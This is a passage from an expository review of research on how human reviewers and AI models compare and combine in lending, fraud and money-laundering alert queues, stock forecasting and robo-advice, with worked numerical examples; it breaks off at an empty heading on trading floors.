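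A reviewer could correctly predict which borrowers were more likely to default and still set all their rates too high. Woo and colleagues suggest that staff may have raised rates partly out of caution, because they would suffer more for a default than for an excessive rate.

### Where the machine did better

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) has stronger evidence because the lender ran an experiment. One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. Because the two groups of applicants were equivalent, researchers can compare their loans without guessing how refused applicants would have behaved.

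The machine's loans were more profitable than the underwriters' by 2.7 percentage points, on a base of 26.4%. The machine's loans had interest rates 0.44 points higher and a default rate 1.6 points lower. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people performed about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones.

Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. Several lenders often compete for the same car buyer, so an underwriter has to offer attractive terms to win the loan. This lender required an exception and a higher rate for risky borrowers when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter could avoid both by keeping the loan just under 125%.

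The loans that underwriters approved just below 125% went to borrowers with lower credit scores, higher debts relative to income and more past bankruptcies. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters'. The gap in profitability was 7.5 points, nearly three times the overall gap. The underwriters may have judged these borrowers accurately and lent to them anyway.

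The profit figures cover only funded loans, and a machine that charges more may fund fewer of them. If it funded 9% fewer loans of the same size, its total profit would be no higher than the underwriters'. The experiment also compares a person alone with a machine alone, so it can't show how an underwriter would have done after seeing the machine's recommendation.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that had no scoring algorithm from 2011 to 2015. The lender randomly assigned borrowers to officers, who read each borrower's file and could phone the borrower. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend.

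Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then used the rest to test a rule that gave larger loans to borrowers with a higher predicted chance of repaying. The rule would have increased the lender's profit by at least 38%. Because it only changed the sizes of loans that officers had approved, Liu did not have to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. The estimate still depends on whether a borrower who repaid CNY 40,000 would also have repaid CNY 70,000.

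The model found 147 facts that helped to predict repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also mostly weighed each fact separately, whereas the model could account for how one fact changes the meaning of another. For example, a sudden rise in sales might be a good sign for an old shop but a worrying one for a new shop.

Officers also reacted too strongly to striking bad news in the accounts, giving borrowers with such news loans that were too small. Such news appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not. If one borrower in ten defaults overall, a borrower with striking bad news has about a 16.5% chance of default. That is higher than 10%, but about five out of six such borrowers would still repay.

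The same bad news that led officers to misread the files also prompted them to learn more from borrowers. Liu measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the facts in the file could not explain, and this part strongly predicted how loans turned out. It was larger after striking news, presumably because a strange figure gives an officer a reason to call the borrower.

### Unequal treatment

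An officer who can override a model can favour some borrowers over others, which may be unlawful even when it makes business sense. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) cites a 2008 case against Countrywide Bank, part of a large US mortgage lender. A federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that competitive market forces justified different loan terms for African American and White borrowers. Earlier courts had objected that this argument would let lenders price loans on "subjective criteria beyond creditworthiness". An officer who cuts rates only for customers who threaten to leave could unintentionally give one racial group better terms if its members are more likely to bargain.

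A bank can look for unequal treatment by comparing overrides among applicants who received the same recommendation from the model. Suppose the model recommends refusing 100 applicants from each of two groups. Officers approve 30 from the first group, of whom 27 repay, and 10 from the second, all of whom repay. The higher repayment rate among those approved from the second group suggests that officers demanded more from that group before overriding the model.

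This is not proof, because officers applying a single standard would produce the same figures if the second group contained a few excellent applicants and many hopeless ones. To rule this out, the bank would need to know how the 90 applicants it refused from the second group would have repaid, and it has no such records.

Full automation removes the loan officer's favouritism, but someone still needs to check the decisions for bias. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* examines a platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention, using data on 79,251 loans from 2019 and 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. For the 2019 loans, the data include the lender's target profit on each loan, which an auditor can compare between groups of borrowers. An officer who lowers someone's rate by half a percentage point leaves no comparable record unless the bank requires the officer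 to write down the reason.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Jansen and colleagues, like Liu, compared a machine with people who didn't have a model's advice. The officers in Chen and colleagues' study had already seen the AI's recommendation, so they could improve on it even if they would have done worse alone. Liu's officers were bad at reading files, but a model could have read the files for them while they made the calls.

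The officers also had different access to borrowers. At both Chinese lenders, they could speak to the applicant. In the US, most car loans go through a dealer, who sends the application to several lenders electronically. The underwriter works from much the same data that the machine uses and is under pressure to win the loan.

Overrides also help more when the model is crude. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans that a scorecard had rated before managers set the final rating. Managers changed the ratings substantially, partly because the scorecard distinguished too little between borrowers in different industries. Fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce their choices with over 95% accuracy. A bank could therefore build most of these corrections into a better scorecard, leaving managers less to add. It should first check that the corrections are right,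 because a model can copy a manager's bad habits just as accurately.

Economic conditions matter too. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human underwriting of US car loans before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The lenders were more likely to automate a decision once an applicant's credit score passed certain thresholds, so she compared borrowers just above and just below each threshold, who were otherwise alike.

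Before the pandemic, loans approved by models and loans approved by people had similar default rates. These borrowers had fairly high credit scores, so the result fits the finding that people match models on low-risk loans. After the pandemic began, the loans approved by models defaulted more often. Underwriters had responded by making smaller and shorter loans, and they could discount credit scores that payment relief had inflated. The models had been trained on data from years without a pandemic or this kind of payment relief.

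Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans during the pandemic, and Khoei notes that this may explain part of the increase in defaults. But she also found that lenders that had automated everything did worse than those that still used some underwriters, especially with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores.

The lenders that still had underwriters sent them only a slightly larger share of loans during the pandemic, because the existing staff were already busy and hiring more took time. So a lender that wants people to take over in a crisis has to keep them employed even in years when the machine does just as well.

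## Workload and alert queues: records of limited attention

A bank's reviewers have a fixed number of working hours for all their cases, so how well they judge one case depends partly on how many others are waiting. This problem is worst in teams that handle fraud and money laundering, where a model can produce far more alerts than anyone has time to read. Two large sets of records, one from a lender and one from stock analysts, show financial judgement getting worse as workload increases, though neither covers people reviewing an AI system's output.

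### Loans approved on busy days

Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, studied 49,680 loans made between 2005 and 2008 by 415 employees of a large US credit union, a lender owned by its customers. Its guidelines, based on automated risk scoring, recommended refusing applicants with a credit score below 620 or a debt-to-income ratio above 45%. Loan officers could override the guidelines if they recorded their reasons, and about 80% of the loans included some exception.

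The researchers measured soft information by counting words such as "family", "job" and "I think" in employees' notes about the borrower from the 45 days before the loan. A one-standard-deviation increase in soft information normally lowered the chance of the credit union writing off the loan by 0.26 percentage points, from an average of 2.21%.

The benefit shrank or disappeared when officers were likely to be rushed or distracted. The table shows how many percentage points worse the effect of the same increase in soft information was at these times than at others.

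| When the officer approved the loan | Loan written off (average 2.21%) | Borrower defaulted on a loan from the credit union (average 15.10%) |
|---|---|---|
| On a busy day | +0.23 | +1.93 |
| After 4 pm on Friday, or on Saturday | +1.05 | +2.15 |
| Within four days of a major holiday | +0.77 | +2.32 |

Just before a weekend, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of soft information raised the chance of a write-off by about 0.8 percentage points compared with using none.

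Campbell and colleagues found no systematic difference in borrowers' credit scores or debts between these periods and others. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because officers left their most difficult files until the end of the week. They did not find the effect after 4 pm on other weekdays or earlier on Fridays. Their results generally held in a much smaller sample of loans from call-centre officers, who received applications at random.

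The evidence for busy days is weaker. The researchers counted a day as busy if it was in the top quarter of an officer's days by number of words written in her notes. A complicated borrower can require pages of notes, so some "busy" days may just be days with a hard case.

Workload did not affect how well officers used hard information such as credit scores. A lender could therefore let officers decide straightforward files on a Friday afternoon and hold those that depend on the borrower's story until Monday. A heavy workload also did less harm when the approving officer had written most of the notes herself, which is a reason not to hand a file to a colleague just to clear a backlog.

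Loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study also did worse around public holidays and, for part of the year, at peak hours, even though they had an AI system's recommendation. That study had weaker controls, but it suggests that a recommendation does not protect people from the effects of a heavy workload.

### Forecasts later in the day

Stock analysts often forecast the earnings of several companies in one day. Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) examined 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015 in *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*. They compared each forecast with those of other analysts covering the same company at about the same time, so that companies with unpredictable earnings would not distort the results. Average accuracy on this measure fell by 18.5% from an analyst's first forecast of the day to the second.

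Part of this drop reflects differences between analysts and between days. The researchers therefore compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day. Their estimate implied a fall of about 0.05 standard deviations from the first forecast to the second, roughly half the raw difference, and about 0.11 from the first to the fifth. This comparison relies on about a third of the forecasts, because on most days an analyst issued only one.

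Analysts also took more shortcuts. An analyst's second forecast was about 11% more likely than her first to repeat an earlier forecast of her own, and about 8% more likely to move towards the average of other analysts' forecasts. The equivalent shortcut for someone reviewing a model's output would be to accept its recommendation. If reviewers do this more as they tire, a bank's override rate would fall during a shift.

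Hirshleifer and colleagues could not fully rule out that analysts start with the companies they know most about. Their results were similar when they left out forecasts that followed an earnings announcement, which makes that possibility less likely. Researchers also disagree about whether people suffer from decision fatigue, as Hirshleifer acknowledges in NBER's *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors*, and one large experiment across many laboratories found no discernible effect of this kind.

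A bank can avoid the ordering problem by shuffling its review queue. If reviewers see cases in random order and still make more mistakes towards the end, the difficulty of the later cases can't be the reason.

### From score to report

An alert queue combines a model with one or more layers of human review. In outline, it works like this:

1. A model gives each payment, application or account a score for how suspicious it looks.
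2. A cut-off determines which scores produce an alert.
3. A first reviewer examines the alert and either closes it, acts on it or escalates it.
4. A senior reviewer investigates the escalated cases, with more time and sometimes a call to the customer.
5. If the bank suspects a crime that it must report, it files a report with the authorities. In the US, this is a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, part of the Treasury.

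*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the first four steps at a large online retailer. The retailer's model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved purchases that scored below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed those in between, along with some purchases that the retailer's own rules had picked out. They could see the billing and delivery addresses, the customer's device and the card's history, and could approve, decline or escalate the purchase.

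Money-laundering alerts usually concern a pattern of transactions, so the reviewer has to reconstruct a customer's activity over weeks or months. She also gets less feedback than a fraud analyst, because no victim reports the cases the bank missed.

### Why most alerts are false

At the retailer, about 15% of the purchases that analysts reviewed were fraudulent, and the rest were made by legitimate customers. The data come from one company in late 2019, but the figure is based on known outcomes.

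Vendors and commentators often say that more than 90% of money-laundering alerts are false, but these figures are hard to trace to an original measurement and hard to interpret. If a bank counts every alert it closes without a report as false, the percentage reflects its reviewers' decisions and includes any alerts about real launderers they wrongly cleared. An alert that leads to a report isn't necessarily correct either, because a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime.

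Still, we would expect around 90% of alerts to be false even when a useful model is looking for something rare. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes a model that screens applications for bank accounts. It catches 57.9% of frauds when its cut-off is set to flag 5% of honest applicants. Suppose one application in 100 is fraudulent. Out of 10,000 applications, the model would flag about 58 frauds and 495 honest people, so about 90% of its alerts would be false. Yet a flagged application would be about ten times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, so it would be well worth reviewing if somebody has the time.

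### A thousand alerts and time for two hundred

Suppose a bank's model produces 1,000 fraud alerts a day, of which 100 are real. The bank ranks them by score.

| Position in the ranking | Average chance of fraud | Frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 30% | 60 |
| 201–400 | 10% | 20 |
| 401–600 | 5% | 10 |
| 601–800 | 3% | 6 |
| 801–1,000 | 2% | 4 |

A review takes 12 minutes, costs $10 and catches 90% of frauds. A missed fraud costs $1,000. Under the cost-based rule from the section on theory, an alert is worth reviewing if its chance of fraud is above about 1.1%, because a review then prevents more than $10 in fraud losses on average. Suppose all 1,000 alerts meet this condition.

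The bank's five reviewers can each spend eight hours a day on alerts, which is enough time for 200 reviews. They review the top 200 alerts and catch 54 frauds. If the 200th alert has a 15% chance of fraud, then the bank's cut-off in practice is 15%, even if its policy sets a different one.

Changing the cost of an error does not move this cut-off. If a missed fraud cost $2,000 instead of $1,000, any alert with more than about a 0.6% chance of being fraud would be worth reviewing, but the 201st alert would still go unread. Hiring five more reviewers would lower the cut-off, perhaps to 7%. They would catch another 18 frauds a day, saving $18,000 at $1,000 per fraud, for $2,000 worth of reviews. So the bank should base the number of reviewers it employs on the cost of errors, but on any given day, which alerts they read depends on how many reviewers there are.

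The cut-off also changes with the volume of alerts. If alerts double before Christmas but the number of staff does not, some payments that staff would have reviewed in November go through unreviewed in December.

A bank may be tempted to raise the model's cut-off until it produces only 200 alerts. The same 800 cases would go unread, but there would be no backlog to show that the team is too small. One US bank capped its alerts to match its staffing, as described under incident reports below.

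The bank could instead ask its five reviewers to work faster. The table assumes that shorter reviews catch a smaller share of frauds.

| Minutes per review | Alerts reviewed | Share of frauds a review catches | Frauds caught | Frauds missed in reviewed alerts | Frauds missed in unread alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 90% | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| 6 | 400 | 75% | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.4 | 1,000 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 0 |

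Halving the review time helps here because the second 200 alerts contain enough fraud to outweigh the lower quality of each review. It would stop helping if a six-minute review caught less than 67.5% of frauds. Reviewing every alert is the worst of the three options, although the bank could then truthfully say that a person had checked each one.

Shorter reviews also mean that more of the missed frauds are in cleared alerts and fewer are in unread ones. Someone may return to an unread alert on a quiet day. Once a reviewer clears an alert, it is marked as checked, and her colleagues have less reason to look at that customer again. The bank may also use her decision to train its next model, which would then learn to treat similar frauds as harmless.

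A bank can find out which row describes it by having a second person spend the full 12 minutes on each alert in a random sample of cleared and unread alerts. Without this sample, the bank knows only about the frauds it caught and those that victims reported.

### Sending each case to the right reviewer

Reviewers differ in which alerts they judge well. One analyst may be good at spotting stolen identities, while another too often rejects older customers. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate whether the model or a particular person is most likely to judge a case correctly, then assign the case accordingly. An escalation threshold based only on the model's confidence does not account for differences between reviewers.

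Workload limits make this harder, because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose an experienced analyst and a new one each have time for one more alert. On the first alert, the experienced analyst has a 95% chance of being right and the new one has 90%. On the second, the chances are 90% and 60%. A system that assigns each alert in turn to the best analyst available gives the first to the experienced analyst and the second to the new one, for an average of 1.55 right decisions. Swapping them raises the average to 1.80. The experienced analyst is better at both, but she should take the second alert because her advantage is larger there.

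Researchers seldom have data on many real analysts deciding the same cases, so Alves and colleagues simulated a team of 50 analysts reviewing bank account applications. They set capacity limits for each batch of applications, because a team with enough time over a month may still have too little on a given day. In some scenarios, half of the analysts were absent. A model automatically declined the riskiest 5% of applications, analysts reviewed the next riskiest until they ran out of time, and the system accepted the rest.

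The researchers compared assigning these cases to analysts at random with assigning them by each analyst's predicted errors. The table shows the weighted total of errors when analysts could review up to half of each batch of 250. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly declined applicant as about 1/19. The model alone scored 918.

| Simulated team | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted errors |
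|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 759 | 765 |
| Standard analysts | 739 | 782 |
| Analysts heavily swayed by the model's score | 815 | 783 |
| Analysts who rely on fewer facts | 752 | 737 |
| Analysts prone to rejecting older applicants | 722 | 687 |

Every team did better than the model alone. But predicting individual analysts' errors helped only when the analysts followed simple patterns, and for standard analysts it did worse than random assignment. Alves and colleagues suggest that their data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts would miss them. A bank with few confirmed frauds would have the same difficulty.

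Members of the team that relied on the model's score were about as accurate individually as the standard analysts, yet with random assignment they reduced the cost of errors by 11%, compared with 20% for the standard team. Reviewers can't correct mistakes they share with the model, which is the problem of overlapping evidence that Amin and colleagues describe.

More review time did not always help either. When the share of applications the mixed team could review rose from 20% to 50%, the cost of errors under random assignment hardly changed. The extra reviews covered less suspicious applications, where analysts probably did as much damage by declining honest people as they prevented by catching fraud. The earlier example of 1,000 alerts leaves out such mistakes, so it may overstate the benefit of hiring.

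*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a second estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A planning program then assigns the whole batch of cases at once to minimise the expected cost of errors, without giving any analyst more cases than they have time for.

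The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank normally has. The fraud model learns from all cases, including those that people usually handle, so it can take over some of them if half the team is ill. In tests with different teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and performed about as well as competing methods, or better, in every scenario.

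These results come from simulated analysts. In *FiFAR*, an analyst's chance of making a mistake depends on the application and the model's score but not on how many cases she has already seen, so the simulation leaves out fatigue and time pressure. If real analysts make more mistakes as they approach their daily limit, a program that assigns everyone cases up to that limit will do worse than the simulation predicts. Alves and colleagues say that a working system would need data from real analysts.

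### Professional analysts and real purchases

Two experiments did use real analysts. In the first, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts judged 1,300 real purchases from an online retailer, all of which the model was uncertain about. At first the analysts saw only the details of each purchase. Later they also saw the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had affected the score most, in red if they made fraud seem more likely and in green if less likely. Three software tools produced these lists.

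Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, who had not seen these purchases before, and 500 purchases in each condition. They changed several things:

- In the first experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent. The follow-up used the real rate of 15%.
- Analysts could now escalate a case, as they do at work.
- The main measure was money lost instead of accuracy. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase, and a wrongly declined purchase cost 80% of its value.
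- Two new conditions used sham explanations, which listed either random facts or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp.

The ranges in the table cover the three explanation tools.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Seconds per case, first experiment | Accuracy, follow-up | Seconds per case, follow-up | Escalated, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
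| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 | 2.6–3.2% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but this effect was not statistically significant. In the follow-up, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

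The artificial fraud rate may explain much of the difference. Analysts who are used to seeing fraud in about one case in seven will approve too many purchases when half of them are fraudulent. A bank that tests its reviewers on a sample with much more fraud than they usually see could misjudge its own software.

Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because someone who approved every purchase without reading it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The score raised accuracy mainly because analysts declined fewer legitimate purchases. They caught about half of the frauds with or without it. The money lost to errors fell from 9.5% to 8.9% of the possible total, a difference that was not statistically significant.

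Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. The follow-up counts 600 seconds of a senior analyst's time for each escalated case, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. The first reviewers became only about 6 seconds faster. The saving depends on the 600-second figure, which the researchers chose partly by consulting the analysts. They also assumed that senior analysts are always right, so the results can't show what happens when a bank's senior reviewers are overloaded too.

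Reviewers each checked about 45 purchases an hour without the score, 70 with it, and 53 with the slowest explanation tool. A bank that adds explanations may therefore leave more alerts unread than one that shows only the score.

The analysts worked first without the score, then with it, and then with explanations, so practice could explain some of the speed they gained when the score was introduced. It can't explain why they slowed down again when explanations appeared.

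The claim that explanations don't help is less certain. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% to 41% with explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter a great deal if it were real. With so few frauds, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

Explanations did make analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score and of 27% to 36% with genuine explanations. The sham explanations lowered their opinion of the information but did not make their decisions detectably worse. Studies that rely on users' opinions are therefore weaker evidence of better decisions. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, for example, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) showed analysts at a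 major Dutch bank similar past cases. The analysts found this useful and easy to use, but their approval alone can't show whether it improved their decisions.

The loan evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, benefited from seeing the model's reasons. But spotting contradictions among those reasons takes time, and fraud analysts spend about a minute on each purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model was picking up the same signals the analysts already used. Based on interviews with the analysts, they suggest that the software could use explanations to highlight relevant details on the screen, so that analysts don't have to read an extra list.

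### Language models as investigators

Some developers now want language models to investigate alerts as well as score them. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) applies AI agents to money-laundering compliance narratives, which explain why activity looks suspicious. If a model can gather the evidence and draft the narrative, a reviewer may be able to handle several times as many alerts.

*AMLBench* (2026) tests language models on tracing stolen or laundered funds in real blockchain incidents. Each model receives some initial clues and a period to investigate. It then queries transactions, choosing each query based on what the last one returned, until it is ready to submit a result. Every model gets the same guidance and tools, which makes it possible to attribute differences in the results to the models themselves. An early mistake is particularly dangerous because it can misdirect every later query.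 A person who sees only the final result may then be looking at a neat trail of transactions that leads away from the culprit.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. The system must base its reasoning on retrieved evidence, and a further check tests whether its explanation matches its decision by considering how the decision would change if the facts were different. The system scored 0.98 out of 1 for the validity of its citations and 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its statements, but only 0.62 for deciding which alerts to escalate.

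The last figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of escalations that were correct with the share of alerts needing escalation that the system found. If both shares were 62%, the system would escalate 62 of every 100 alerts that needed it and miss the other 38. It would also escalate 38 alerts that did not need it.

The gap between 0.98 and 0.62 matters to the people who review such a system. A busy analyst can quickly check that a cited transaction exists, and it almost always will. But the analyst learns little from this about whether the system was right to close the alert, because a file can cite only genuine transactions and still leave out the one that matters. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends more on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence than on getting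 information faster.

None of these scores measures how well an analyst and a language model perform together. A bank could test this with an experiment like those done with fraud analysts. It could show analysts the model's draft for half of its alerts and no draft for the other half, keep suspicious cases at their real rate, and measure time, escalations and missed cases. People would also need to investigate a random sample of the alerts that the model closed by itself, because no analyst would otherwise see the mistakes among them.

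## Records from investment research, robo-advice and trading

A stock has a price whether or not an investor buys it, so researchers can check a forecast, or even a rejected trade, against what happened later. This is harder in lending, because a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The main difficulty with investment records is telling skill from luck, since stock prices move for many reasons that neither a person nor a model could have predicted. It therefore takes a great many cases to show that one forecaster is better than another.

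### An AI analyst that uses human forecasts

Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of a share's price 12 months ahead. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a model to make the same forecasts and compared its forecasts with 820,099 made by analysts from 2001 to 2018.

For each analyst's forecast, the model made its own from public information available just beforehand. This information included the company's accounts, its past share returns and the tone of its regulatory filings, as well as industry data and economic indicators. The researchers trained the model on data from at least the previous three years and left out all analysts' forecasts. They then retrained it with the analysts' recent forecasts, experience and past accuracy added to the data.

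The table shows how often one forecast was closer to the outcome than the other. The published version predicts returns instead of prices and adds news and social media to the data. Its figures come from Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) and, for the last row, from the blog of Alpha Architect, an asset manager.

| Comparison | 2022 draft | Published version |
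|---|---|---|
| AI beats analysts | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| AI beats analysts after a correction for their predictable biases | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| AI with human forecasts beats AI alone | 55.8% | 54.8% |

Analysts tend to be optimistic, and the median target price in a draft by Cao and colleagues was 8% too high. They calculated that correcting such biases closed about 69% of the gap between analysts and AI. The same calculation with the published figures gives only about 22%, so most of the AI's advantage probably comes from something other than avoiding predictable mistakes. Alpha Architect gives a figure that implies no improvement from the correction.

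Human forecasts added most for companies with rarely traded shares, those with volatile earnings, and companies with few buildings or machines but valuable research or expertise. They also added more for companies with heavy debts, which are at greater risk of financial distress. An analyst who knows an industry well may understand things about such companies that are not in their accounts.

The analysts in this study never saw the AI's forecasts. The model combined the inputs into the final forecast, using past results to weight each human input. It could therefore avoid the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe, and fatigue and overconfidence did not affect the weighting. The result shows that analysts have information the model lacks, but it can't show that an analyst who received the AI's forecast would improve on it. The average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found is a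 reason to doubt that the analyst would.

A brokerage could copy the method by collecting its analysts' estimates before they see the model's and using the model to combine them, but the analysts would have to give up the final say.

### How much the combination gains

Cao and colleagues also counted extreme errors, meaning errors larger than 90% of those that analysts had made on the same company in the previous three years. In the draft, the combined model avoided 76.3% of analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the AI's. In the published version, the figures are about 90% and 40%.

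The draft's first figure sounds like a large benefit of combining people with AI, but the AI alone did just as well. Analysts made extreme errors in 10.8% of cases, and in 2.5% of cases both they and the AI did. So the AI alone avoided

(10.8 − 2.5) ÷ 10.8 = 77%

of the analysts' extreme errors. Across all cases, the draft's figures imply that the combined model made extreme errors about 9.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the AI alone. This is a useful reduction, though much smaller than 76.3% suggests.

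The large sample also makes the results look more certain than they are. If twenty analysts forecast one company's share price in the same month, a single surprise can make all twenty wrong. The analysts' success rate against the AI ranged from 25.9% in 2001 to 51.8% in 2010, far more variation than 820,099 independent contests would produce. The combined model beat the AI alone in 16 of the 18 years, which is stronger evidence than the overall percentage.

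In another test, portfolios performed much worse with human input. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) uses AI agents to choose stocks and measures the portfolio's performance by its Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe asset by the volatility of returns. The best ratio was 1.09 with AI agents alone and 0.11 when human analysts joined them. Every portfolio with human input had a lower ratio than the market. The researchers suggest that the analysts overreacted and reversed their positions too quickly in volatile markets.

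The two results are compatible if the method of combination matters. Cao and colleagues' model could learn to give little weight to analysts with poor records, whereas a system that gave every analyst a fixed vote could not discount them.

### A month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ruled in March 2023 that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked the service there from 31 March to 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used the ban to study what happens when analysts lose an AI tool. They had data on 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies, and about a third of the analysts worked in Italy. They compared these analysts with foreign analysts of the same company, so news about the company could not explain any difference between the two groups.

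During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the likelihood that analysts in the country would issue any forecast for a company fell by 10.9% relative to foreign analysts. The number of forecasts per analyst fell by 0.14, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some analysts may have evaded the ban by routing their internet connection through another country, in which case the true effect of losing ChatGPT would be larger.

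The draft compared the ban with the preceding three months, so the same result would appear if analysts in Italy always issued relatively few forecasts in April. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), makes this explanation less likely. Using software that detects AI-written text, it found that AI use by analysts in Italy fell during the ban. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. Forecasts also became less accurate.

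Other evidence suggests that AI helps analysts whose employers know how to use it. In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu found more accurate earnings forecasts at brokerages that had adopted more AI, partly because it reduced the decision fatigue described earlier. Cao and colleagues studied analysts who cover companies such as retailers after satellite images of car parks became available. These analysts improved relative to the AI model, but the improvement was significant only at brokerages that were hiring more AI specialists. Brokerages that adopt AI or hire AI specialists may also differ in other ways, so neither result is as convincing as the evidence from the ban.

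*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines an AI platform from FactSet, a financial data company, and reports that analysts' forecast errors rose by 59%. A machine-learning model that used essentially the same information did not become less accurate. Bad information in the reports should have made the model less accurate too, so the more likely explanation is that analysts had more material than they could absorb.

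AI may also change which companies analysts favour. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) follows analysts before and after AI-written text first appeared in their reports. The companies they recommended buying had an average environmental, social and governance score of 4.17 before and 4.52 after. Changes in companies' scores or investors' tastes over the same years could also explain the rise. If AI did cause it, a count of overrides would not show it, because AI would have influenced the analysts before they made a recommendation.

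### Who gains from an automated portfolio

Robo-advice is automated investment advice. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that designed portfolios around each investor's holdings and preferences. Investors who had held fewer than five stocks gained most. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and performed better. The tool barely affected diversification for other investors.

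The mathematics of diversification helps to explain this. If every stock has the same volatility and the same correlation with every other, an equally weighted portfolio of n stocks has

portfolio volatility = stock volatility × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)

If each stock has an annual volatility of 40% and each pair has a correlation of 0.25, portfolio volatility is 28.3% with three stocks, 21.4% with twenty and 20.7% with forty. Going from three stocks to twenty therefore reduces volatility about ten times as much as going from twenty to forty.

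Investors chose whether to adopt the tool. Those who adopted it had more money invested, traded more and already earned better returns for the risk they took, so a simple comparison with non-adopters would overstate the tool's benefits.

D'Acunto and colleagues found that the tool also made adopters less prone to chasing trends and to selling winning stocks while keeping losing ones. These biases did not disappear, which suggests that investors were still making some decisions themselves. Adopters logged in to their accounts more often, which could help them notice problems but also gives them more opportunities to interfere.

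### Switching off in a market fall

Suppose a crash reduces a woman's automated portfolio from $100,000 to $70,000, and she switches off the automation and sells everything. She misses a gain of $14,000 if the market rises 20% before she reinvests, but avoids a loss of $7,000 if it falls another 10%. The sale alone isn't enough to tell whether the override helped, because the result also depends on when she reinvests.

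Her reason for selling matters too. She may have panicked, or she may have lost her job and need the money for rent. In the second case she has soft information that the robo-adviser lacks, and selling may be sensible even if the market recovers the next day. An account record shows the sale, but not the reason unless the company asks for it.

Even a large set of such records from one crash is weak evidence of investors' judgement. If 10,000 people sell in the same week, nearly all of them will look foolish if the market recovers or wise if it falls further. A researcher would need records from several market falls and would have to compare each investor's return with what the automated portfolio would have earned over the same period.

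A robo-advice company could try to prevent panic by offering customers a call with an adviser before they switch off, since the savings-bank customers followed advice more closely when a banker was involved. It could test this by offering the call to a random half of the customers who try to switch off. It should count the people who needed cash separately, because persuading them to stay invested would not be a success.

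### Closing the trading floor

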